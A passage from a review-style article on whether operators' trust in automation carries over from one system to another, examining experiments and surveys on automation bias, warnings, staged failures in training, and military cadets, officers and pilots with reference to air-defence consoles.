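| Operator who has seen the new console label 49 of 50 aircraft correctly | 96% | 95% |

Experience with either console greatly reduces the effect of the news. But the model gives every error the same weight, whereas an operator might give far more weight to one that killed people. Operators would also learn about the failure in more detail from Army training than from a newspaper article, and that detail could show whether the new console has the same fault.

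Citizens cannot choose whether a person or an algorithm calculates their benefits, so Longoni and colleagues also studied whether people would apply for the benefit at all. Operators likewise cannot choose which console the army buys, but an operator who distrusts a console can, for example, check each label against the raw radar return. The stories in the government experiments did not give people an equivalent choice, so the experiments cannot show whether distrust of this kind would change how someone uses a system.

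The component experiments measure checking and use, but almost all of their participants were students new to the task. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Lopez and colleagues list it among the experiments that found system-wide trust, and say it recruited military cadets who may have known something about the system. Experienced fighter pilots, by contrast, could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

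### Whether distrust spreads more easily than trust

The evidence that distrust spreads between systems looks stronger than the evidence that trust does. Different teams have found system-wide distrust with gauges, drones and vehicles, while most of the experiments in the previous section found that good experience with one machine did little to raise trust in the next. One reason may be that when trust is already high, a failure lowers it more than a success raises it, as in the Beta model.

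The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, though. In most of the distrust experiments, people used several components of one system at the same time, while in most of the trust experiments they used one machine and then another. When Law and colleagues used the second design with a faulty robot, trust in the robot's next job barely changed. Muir and Moray also found that distrust did not spread to other systems. The main evidence that distrust spreads between separate systems comes from the studies that used stories about government AI, in which participants never used either system.

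People who judge a system as a whole can also trust a faulty part too much, although researchers pay less attention to this. If students treat four drones as one, they underestimate the reliability of each perfect drone by 7.5 percentage points and overestimate that of the faulty one by 22.5. In Shaw's experiment, uninformed students trusted the faulty drone about as much as the perfect ones. Checking a perfect drone too often wastes a few seconds, but an operator who checks a faulty one too seldom could attack a friendly vehicle. Similarly, an operator who trusts a whole console because most of its functions work well could trust its one poor function too much.

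None of the component experiments replaced the faulty aid with a new one, which is what an army does when it changes consoles. Operators who had struggled with a poor console might expect the new one to be just as bad, as averaging predicts. They might instead welcome it, much as the students with one voice assistant came to value the rooms where the lights still worked.

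## Experiments on training, instructions and warnings

What an army teaches its operators about a new console before they use it affects their initial trust, and can make the default trust they carry over from earlier machines matter less. An operator who has learned where the new console tends to go wrong has less reason to judge it by the old one.

Trainers can describe the machine, warn people about it, or let them practise with it while it fails. Most experiments on these methods used drivers and students, and several recorded what people did as well as how much they said they trusted the machine.

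### What drivers hear before the first drive

In an experiment published in 2018 by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, 40 people spent 17 minutes in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway while they worked on another task. Before the drive, each person received an introduction designed either to raise or to lower their trust. Drivers could choose whether to take over from the car in two situations, but in a third they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

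The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers who received the trust-raising version also looked at the road less and at their other task more. In the emergency, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If each group had 20 people, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

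When taking over was optional, drivers given the trust-raising introduction had 3.65 to 5 times the odds of overruling the car. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because people who trust a car more would be expected to leave it alone. The experiment also had no group with a neutral introduction, so it cannot show whether praise made drivers careless or criticism made them careful.

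Psychologists at Ulm University studied how prior information affects trust after a malfunction. In one of two simulator experiments they published in 2019, 47 people (average age 27) played a game on a tablet while a car drove and overtook by itself. Some had learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car pull over, and had experienced one such stop during practice. The others knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for about half of each group.

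| Average trust (1 to 7) | Before the malfunction | Just after | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the cause in advance (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Did not know the cause (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |

Trust fell significantly only among people who did not know the cause, and it soon recovered. Learning about the weakness did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive (5.19, compared with 5.33 among those who had not learned about it). That is encouraging for instructors who worry that honesty about a console's faults will put operators off. But the researchers tested each group separately and did not compare the two falls. With only 11 or 12 people in each group, the difference between them might not have been significant.

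The informed drivers had both heard about the malfunction and experienced one, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. In the other Ulm experiment, all 31 participants experienced a malfunction during practice, but nobody explained the cause. When the car malfunctioned again during the main drive, trust still dropped from 5.69 to 5.06 before recovering. Perhaps the explanation steadied trust more than the experience did, though this comparison is between different people in slightly different experiments.

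Trust also fell when the car worked as designed. In the same experiment, the car twice prompted the driver to take over because it had reached a known limit. Trust dipped after the first request and recovered. After the second, late in the drive, it fell and was still falling at the last measurement. Operators could similarly lose trust in a console that hands difficult aircraft back to them, even if handing them back is correct.

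The Ulm researchers did not measure reliance. Steady trust after a malfunction is good if people had already taken possible malfunctions into account when deciding how much to trust the system. It is bad if they are just excusing the machine's errors, as Dzindolet's students may have done after learning why the aid might err.

### Hearing about failures and meeting them

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared the effects of telling people that a machine can fail with those of letting them see it fail. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when it detected a fault, such as a leaking valve, then named the cause and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two minor tasks, so checking the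 aid took attention away from those.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students first practised finding and repairing faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the experimenters told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. During this training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for one group and correctly diagnosed all ten for the other.

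A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only told that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

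The warning alone did not prepare most people for the first miss. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference in percentages is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. By the second miss, the groups were nearly equal, apparently because the warned group had learned from experiencing one real failure.

The training did not lead participants to check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of all participants ordered the wrong repair. The aid had already missed two faults during the test, the second immediately before the wrong diagnosis. Participants had learned that the aid could fail to sound an alarm, but they still trusted its diagnosis when it sounded one.

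An earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarize, found the opposite pattern. The aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training. These participants then checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. A 2008 journal article that appears to describe the same experiment, with 24 participants, concludes that exposure to failures reduces careless reliance but may not remove it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about 21% of participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

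These results clearly show component-specific trust, or at least component-specific checking. They contrast with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust of one function spreads to another function of the same component, and with the gauge and drone experiments. The Berlin students had practised the task for hours, much longer than participants in most of those experiments, which fits the suggestion that people learn to judge a system's parts separately as they get to know it. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable, since a fault in one function is weak evidence of faults in the others. But it means more work for instructors, because air-defence trainees who have seen the console mislabel aircraft may be no better prepared for an aircraft that it fails to display.

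### How long the effect of a failure lasts

In a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid for either half an hour or two hours. They warned all the students to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong, the next 5 or 20 were correct, depending on the length of the session, and the last was wrong. The other half saw a wrong diagnosis only at the end.

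At the end, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%). Session length made no significant difference. Both students who followed the wrong diagnosis despite seeing an early failure were in the two-hour sessions, which might mean that the effect of seeing a failure fades with time, but two people are too few to tell.

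Students who saw an early failure in the two-hour sessions lost trust sharply. They regained it slowly as the aid went on working, but never to the level of the students who had seen no failure. Even as their trust recovered, they kept checking more thoroughly. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% in the other group, and this gap persisted throughout. A trainer who relied only on questionnaires would therefore have overestimated how quickly the effect of the failure was fading. The students who checked more took no longer, on average, to accept or reject a diagnosis.

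Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading that contradicted it. Four of these five could not properly report the readings afterwards, so they seem to have looked without taking the information in. Training that rewards operators for opening the right displays could therefore teach them to open the displays without absorbing what they show.

Far fewer students followed the final wrong diagnosis in this experiment (11 of 88, or 12.5%) than in the one with missed faults (74%). This may be partly because the experimenters admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, and people who can do a task well themselves are better able to notice a machine's mistakes.

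*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both experts and novices show it. The Berlin experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". A reduction from 20% to 5% is still worthwhile when the error is an attack on an airliner.

### Why trainers may have to stage failures

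Operators who train on a reliable console may simply never see it fail. If it makes errors at a rate *e*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a system made errors in 2% of uses (an invented rate), a trainee would have a 33% chance of seeing an error in 20 uses and an 87% chance in 100. The Berlin results suggest that each kind of error needs its own demonstration, so training would take longer. For a kind that occurs once in 200 uses, a trainee would need about 460 uses to have a 90% chance of seeing it. Trainers who want operators to see such errors will have to add them to the training deliberately.

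Staged failures make the console look worse than it is. Suppose the operator starts with no opinion and sees two errors in ten training uses, the proportion that the Berlin students saw. Under the Beta model from earlier, the operator would then expect the console to be right 75% of the time. If it is really right 98% of the time, the operator's estimate takes about 80 more uses to reach 95%. Trainers could reduce this problem by saying that the errors were deliberate, but it is uncertain whether operators would then take them as seriously, since the Berlin students experienced theirs as real.

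### Warnings about AI

Warnings are easier to provide than practice, and AI products often include them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants looked at pictures of fictional tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and used the more common colour to decide whether a patient had a disease. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI displayed an answer above the picture. It was wrong on ten samples, all of which had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

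The first experiment tested 175 university students, and the other two tested 198 and 243 adults recruited online. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate.

| Experiment | What participants read about errors | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
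| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The same general warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The last row shows how easy the task was. People did it well on their own, and wrong advice made them much worse.

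Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. On average, people did better with the error-rate wording, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The clearest result of the first experiment was that people who read about the 20% error rate did better than people who read nothing, though this difference was significant only in the second half of the trials with the AI.

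The general warning worked in the second experiment but largely failed in the third, which repeated the second with an extra group. While the AI was on, warned and unwarned participants made about the same number of errors. After it was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, whereas the unwarned group did. Vicente and Matute interpret this as a protective effect of the warning, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

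Participants' beliefs about the AI explain little of this. In the first experiment, 17% of the recommendations were wrong. At the end, participants who had read nothing about errors estimated 22%, while the groups that had read a percentage estimated 27% and 35%. The group with the most accurate estimate therefore followed the AI's errors most. A warning that AI makes mistakes gives an operator no reason to check one label more than another. Participants would have needed to know which samples the AI failed on, which is the kind of information the Ulm drivers received when they learned about glare from white trucks.

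A warning can also make people distrust a system that deserves trust. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and others in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Vicente and Matute's own task could not reveal much harm of this kind, because the samples that the AI classified correctly were easy for participants, who hardly needed its advice on them.

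### Whether caution learned on one system carries over to the next

The experiments in Munich, Ulm, Berlin and Spain all tested participants on the system they had just learned about. None then tested them on a different system, so it is still unclear whether an operator who sees failures on an old console becomes more careful with its replacement.

The Berlin results give some reason to doubt that caution about one system carries over to a new one. Caution about one function of an aid did not extend to another function of the same aid, even on the same screen and in the same session, and a new console is a bigger change. Law and colleagues also found that a robot's faults in one job hardly affected people's trust in it for the next.

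But the aid's two functions also required different checks. Noticing a missed fault required participants to keep watching the readings while nothing seemed wrong, whereas catching a wrong diagnosis required them to compare it with particular readings after an alarm. The failures in training may have done more to teach participants a habit of checking than to lower their opinion of the machine. That habit could carry over to a new console that required the same check, even if the operator's trust in the old console did not.

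People may also carry over a machine's mistakes. In the third of the Spanish experiments, unwarned participants still misclassified 24% of the critical samples after the AI was turned off, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. They had adopted its error as their own judgement. An operator who spent years with a console that wrongly labelled aircraft with broken transponders as hostile might likewise come to see them that way, and then reject a new console's correct label.

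At the end of the same experiment, participants rated their trust in AI in healthcare from 1 to 9. Those who had used the AI averaged 6.2 with a warning and 6.3 without, while those who had received the warning but never used the AI averaged 5.8. The three groups differed significantly overall. If this reflects a real effect, receiving 60 recommendations from a flawed system raised people's trust in similar systems more than the warning lowered it.

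Users may also resist a new technology because of their history with an existing one, whatever the new one's merits. Anania, Killilea and Atkinson (2018) make this point in *The Application of Automation Systems for Training*, a paper on simulated crewmates for US Navy patrol aircraft, and describe winning users over to new training systems as a challenge for the Navy. An operator who learned to doubt one console through staged failures might resist the next one too.

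A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether operators carry over a habit of checking labels or a general caution towards machines. Experimenters could train two groups on an old console, let only one group see it mislabel aircraft, and move both to a new console that sometimes mislabels aircraft and sometimes fails to display them. If the group that had seen the errors caught more of the wrong labels but no more of the missing aircraft, it would have carried over the checking habit. If it caught more of both, it would have learned general caution. The experimenters would also need to count how often each group overruled the new console when it was right, because a group that rejected every label would catch all the wrong ones too.

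## Surveys and survey experiments comparing people with different experience

Surveys can compare people who already have years of experience, which a short experiment can't provide, but the groups usually differ in other ways too. Most of the surveys below are survey experiments, which randomly assign the advice or description each person sees, but not how much that person already knows about AI.

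### General experience of AI in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave adults an online task much like the air-defence operator's. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The study was run in 2022 with about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

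After five practice pictures with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. After most answers, a teammate offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described it either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through them. Its advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

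Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant from 0 to 1 on general background in AI. The score combined familiarity (such as following news about AI), experience (programming, and using applications such as translation websites and recognizing them as AI) and knowledge. Two quiz questions measured knowledge, and only 25 people got both right. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with almost no background to avoid the AI's advice, people with a little to follow it too readily, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overrate their understanding.

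The table shows their model's predictions of how often people change their answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The expected rise and fall is there, but it is small. Between the bottom of the combined scale and the peak, the chance of changing an answer rises by five percentage points, which makes the odds about a third higher. The fall is less certain than the rise. In the model, a background score of *B* changes the log odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of changing an answer divided by the chance of keeping it) by

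1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

This is highest when *B* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the fall after the peak depends on a small minority. The 16% in the last row also seems to be the prediction for a score of 1, although nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. In the unadjusted averages, the peak comes earlier, at a score of about 0.2.

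More seriously, these figures include every change of answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Someone who changes 25% of their answers may be relying on the AI too much, or may just be correcting more mistakes. The curve therefore shows how willing people are to follow an AI, but not where algorithm aversion ends or automation bias begins. Participants who did poorly in the practice round provide better evidence that background improves judgement. When those with little AI background made a change that affected accuracy, it corrected a mistake only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most background.

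General attitudes also affected how people used information about the AI. Participants with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to change their answer if they had read that the AI was well tested, but the description of its testing made little difference to those with below-average trust. An operator with low default trust might likewise give little weight to a new console's good trial results.

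Participants followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but followed an AI more often than a human when both were still in training. Rieger and colleagues found a similar order in their X-ray task, with AI between the human expert and the novice.

None of this measures experience with a similar system. An operator with a thousand hours on a rule-based air-defence console could score low on AI background, because the index does not count those hours.

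### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course had invited 529 cadets taking the course to participate, offering a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the 236 cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

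They counted errors only on the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against visible features. Changing an answer to match wrong advice from the AI counted as automation bias, and not switching to follow correct advice counted as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
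| Automation bias, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Answers changed when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Answers changed when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. They did so in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians, but these figures understate the rates because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% CI 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (95% CI 15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, attitudes and AI background. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

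Kahn and colleagues' figures cannot establish their conclusion that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to follow correct advice. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so the 45% of all trials counted as reluctance is about 90% of the trials with correct advice. That count must include many people who had no reason to change their answer because it was already right.

Suppose two groups each receive 100 correct recommendations. Without help, one group is right 77 times and the other 52 times, as in the practice round, and each then corrects ten answers. Both groups leave 90 answers unchanged, but the first corrects 10 of its 23 mistakes and the second only 10 of its 48. Cadets may therefore have been more willing than civilians to accept correct advice when their own answers were wrong. The same problem also affects the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common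 than automation bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. (The overall rates of change in the paper's summary statistics, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, are about twice those in the table, but the ratio between the groups is similar.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

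This finding concerns initial trust, not default trust. It suggests that people like these cadets would adjust their trust in a new console if they learned how thoroughly the army had tested it. Adjusting trust this way helps only if the information is accurate. In this experiment, the information did not predict the advisers' accuracy, because the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

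The attitude questions come closer to measuring default trust. Among civilians, the share who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans was 26.6 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, the share who disagreed was larger by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more likely to call AI dangerous, yet they were more excited about it and saw more benefits in it. These differences largely cancelled out in the overall score for trust in AI, which averaged 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians. That score therefore does not show the cadets' lower expectations of accuracy, which are probably the part of default trust that matters most when an AI labels an aircraft.

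### Whether training explains the cadets' results

The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the comparison as evidence that training works. Horowitz told the outlet that the study suggests such training could be effective, but according to the paper, the study cannot prove that the training works.

The idea is plausible because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets also expect to use military technology in combat, which gives them a reason to learn its limits. But cadets choose to apply and the academy selects among applicants, so they may have been more careful than other young people before their first class. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets.

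The groups also answered three years apart. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and by May 2025 many people had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer, so young civilians might also have been more wary of AI by then. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter, because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI background to the spread of AI tools since 2022.

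The practice scores are a more serious problem. Civilians got only 52% right, when guessing would give 50%, even though they had no time limit and nothing hid the aircraft's features. They either found the task very hard or were not trying. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, and people who click at random will sometimes switch to a wrong answer without trusting anyone. Cadets were much better at the task, so they had better grounds for keeping their first answer.

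The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But a score based on five pictures is a crude measure of ability, because someone who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right and looking competent. The adjustment could therefore have removed only part of the difference in skill or attention.

In the regression, AI background made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice. If learning about AI made the cadets careful, people with more background would be expected to follow it less often. But the model allowed only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed an effect that rises and then falls, as in the nine-country survey. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets were further along that curve, towards good calibration.

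The curve does not clearly support this. The cadets' average score was 0.41, or about 0.39 if the three parts of the index keep their original weights. That is close to the top of the fitted curve, where people change their answers most. The equation predicts that civilians, whose average score was 0.25, would change their answers at almost the same rate as the cadets, but the cadets actually changed theirs much less. The unadjusted averages, which start to fall at lower scores, fit the suggestion better. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from something other than AI background, perhaps general military training, selection, or closer attention to the task.

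In an earlier survey by Pak and colleagues, how well a device worked clearly affected trust among civilian students but not among West Point cadets. In the newer experiment, cadets were the ones who responded to information about quality. Cadets may have changed since 2016, or the tasks may explain the difference. Either way, the two results don't support a general claim that cadets are better than civilians at matching their trust to a machine's reliability.

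West Point could test its teaching more directly by giving the task to cadets before and after they study AI, or by choosing at random which cadets take the course first. Even a clear benefit might not extend to the rest of the army. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers, who may have used older automated systems for years.

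### Officers and cadets judging systems on paper

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These senior officers had long careers, unlike cadets, and most were between 36 and 55 years old. According to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), the survey produced nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole.

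Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which shows people descriptions whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a comparably strong enemy. The officers rated their trust in the technology each time from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

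| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Fully autonomous | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Used for gathering intelligence | Used for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

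Officers were especially distrustful of AI that carried out strikes with full autonomy. It made no significant difference whether the AI operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries used it.

Several of these features describe the results of using a system rather than its reliability. An officer might believe that an AI will work as its designers intended and still object to using it because many civilians would die. The ratings therefore mix trust with approval. Before rating each system, the officers also learned how it had performed, so the ratings do not measure default trust.

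Lushenko emphasizes the officers' scepticism, and one of them wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But on average the officers leaned towards trusting the systems. The average rating across platforms was about 0.65, or 3.6 on the original scale, where 3 is the midpoint.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) appears to report the same survey. The cadets in that paper, like the senior officers, did not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

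Long service may not explain the officers' lower trust in automation. They were also a generation older, and many would be responsible for bringing new systems into service and answering for their failures. Neither survey measured which automated systems people had used or how well those systems had worked, so two officers with 20 years of service would count as equally experienced even if one had used excellent equipment and the other poor equipment.

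West Point cadets were warier of AI's accuracy than young civilians, while the trainee officers in Lushenko's survey were more trusting than their seniors. These results could both be true if cadets' trust falls between that of civilians and senior officers, but the surveys do not establish this order because they used different questions and different cadets.

*Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports a much larger study, in which researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for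 Military Support* (2026), which reproduces the abstract, describes the study as comparing AI with human analysts. If so, a general reluctance to approve strikes cannot fully explain the result.

Another comment on the same page contrasts this finding with reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. Even if the reports are accurate, they don't contradict the experiments, because the participants did not face the same orders and time pressure.

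### Drone operators who had flown crewed aircraft

*Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these surveys to a study of a change of system, because some of the drone operators it surveyed had also flown as crew. The 38 operators completed two online questionnaires, one on their general readiness to trust automation and one on how trustworthy they found drone systems. The researchers then compared operators who had at least 100 hours of experience in crewed aircraft with those who had less.

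The two groups did not differ in their general readiness to trust automation, but those with more crewed experience rated drones as significantly less trustworthy. That experience may have affected their opinion of drones without changing their attitude to automation in general. If so, a general questionnaire about automation could miss attitudes that an operator carries over from a particular earlier system.

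The first result is weak because the survey had so few participants. Even with groups of equal size, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 or larger in Cohen's *d*, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in general attitudes. The survey also measured trust in drones that the operators already flew. Their ratings could reflect good or bad experiences with those drones, and the two groups may have flown different models.

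If crewed flight did lower their trust in drones, a contrast effect could be the reason. Someone used to feeling an aircraft move and looking out of the cockpit may find a drone poor by comparison. Crewed flight may instead have taught them about hazards that other drone operators overlook, in which case their lower trust could be better calibrated. The survey did not measure how reliable the drones were, so it cannot show which group's trust was better calibrated. Crewed aircraft also differ from drones in much more than their automation, so this comparison is looser than one between two air-defence consoles.

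Operators who thought of automation in general as competent, well-meaning and honest also rated drones as more trustworthy. This is what one would expect if default trust influences opinions of particular systems and the influence lasts beyond first use. However, the same result could appear if some people tend to give high ratings on both questionnaires, whatever they think of drones.

Interviews can help explain such ratings. In *Trustworthy UAV Relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues (2023) interviewed six drone operators with varied experience. They found that past experience was important to the operators' trust, and they recommend using training to shape that experience. Six interviews cannot show how large the effect is or whether it usually raises or lowers trust. More detailed questions might help identify its cause. If former aircrew use crewed aircraft as a benchmark, they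 should rate drones lower in most respects. If they have learned about particular hazards, such as losing sight of nearby aircraft, they should give lower ratings mainly to the functions those hazards affect.

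## Studies of military pilots and other serving operators

Studies of serving operators can test whether findings from students and drivers hold for people who have used real systems for years and may depend on them in combat. Serving operators are few and busy, so most of the experiments are small. The best long-term evidence is about one system, which takes control of an F-16 fighter to stop it from hitting the ground. Researchers surveyed and interviewed pilots about it over three years, starting soon after the US Air Force introduced it.

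### Fighter pilots and a faulty drone

In many of the laboratory experiments, one faulty component lowered students' trust in others that worked perfectly. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues looked for the same effect in pilots (*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, 2024). According to PsyPost, 13 active and retired fighter pilots each supervised four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator, on a mission to strike a ground target.

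*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, describes the design of an experiment in which each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones (UAVs). All four drones worked perfectly in two scenarios. In each of the others, one drone fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, pilots rated their trust in the drones. They also chose one drone to carry out the strike, which gave the researchers a measure of behaviour.

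The faulty drone did not significantly lower pilots' trust in the reliable ones, though it demanded more mental effort. The researchers also gave some drones a different type name and suggested that the types had different abilities, in case this helped pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

A result can fall short of significance because there is no effect or because the experiment is too small to detect one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone's error lowers pilots' trust in the other drones by an average of half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change varies between pilots with a standard deviation of one point. An experiment with 13 pilots would have only about a 38% chance of finding a significant fall. For an 80% chance, the true fall would have to be about 0.85 points. If the 13 pilots showed no average change, the 95% confidence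 interval would still run from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.6. Lyons told PsyPost that this was "just one study, with a pretty small sample size" and that other researchers need to repeat it.

Experience may also not explain why the pilots judged the drones separately. No students did the same task, so the experiment cannot show that they would have done worse. The error was easy to see and easy to trace to one drone, and it endangered nobody. A console that labels an airliner as hostile makes a far more serious error, and the operator may not learn which part of the software caused it.

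### A system that takes the controls

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out under hard acceleration. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began installing it across the F-16 fleet in 2013, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Auto-GCAS is conventional automation, more like the air-defence operator's old console than the new one.

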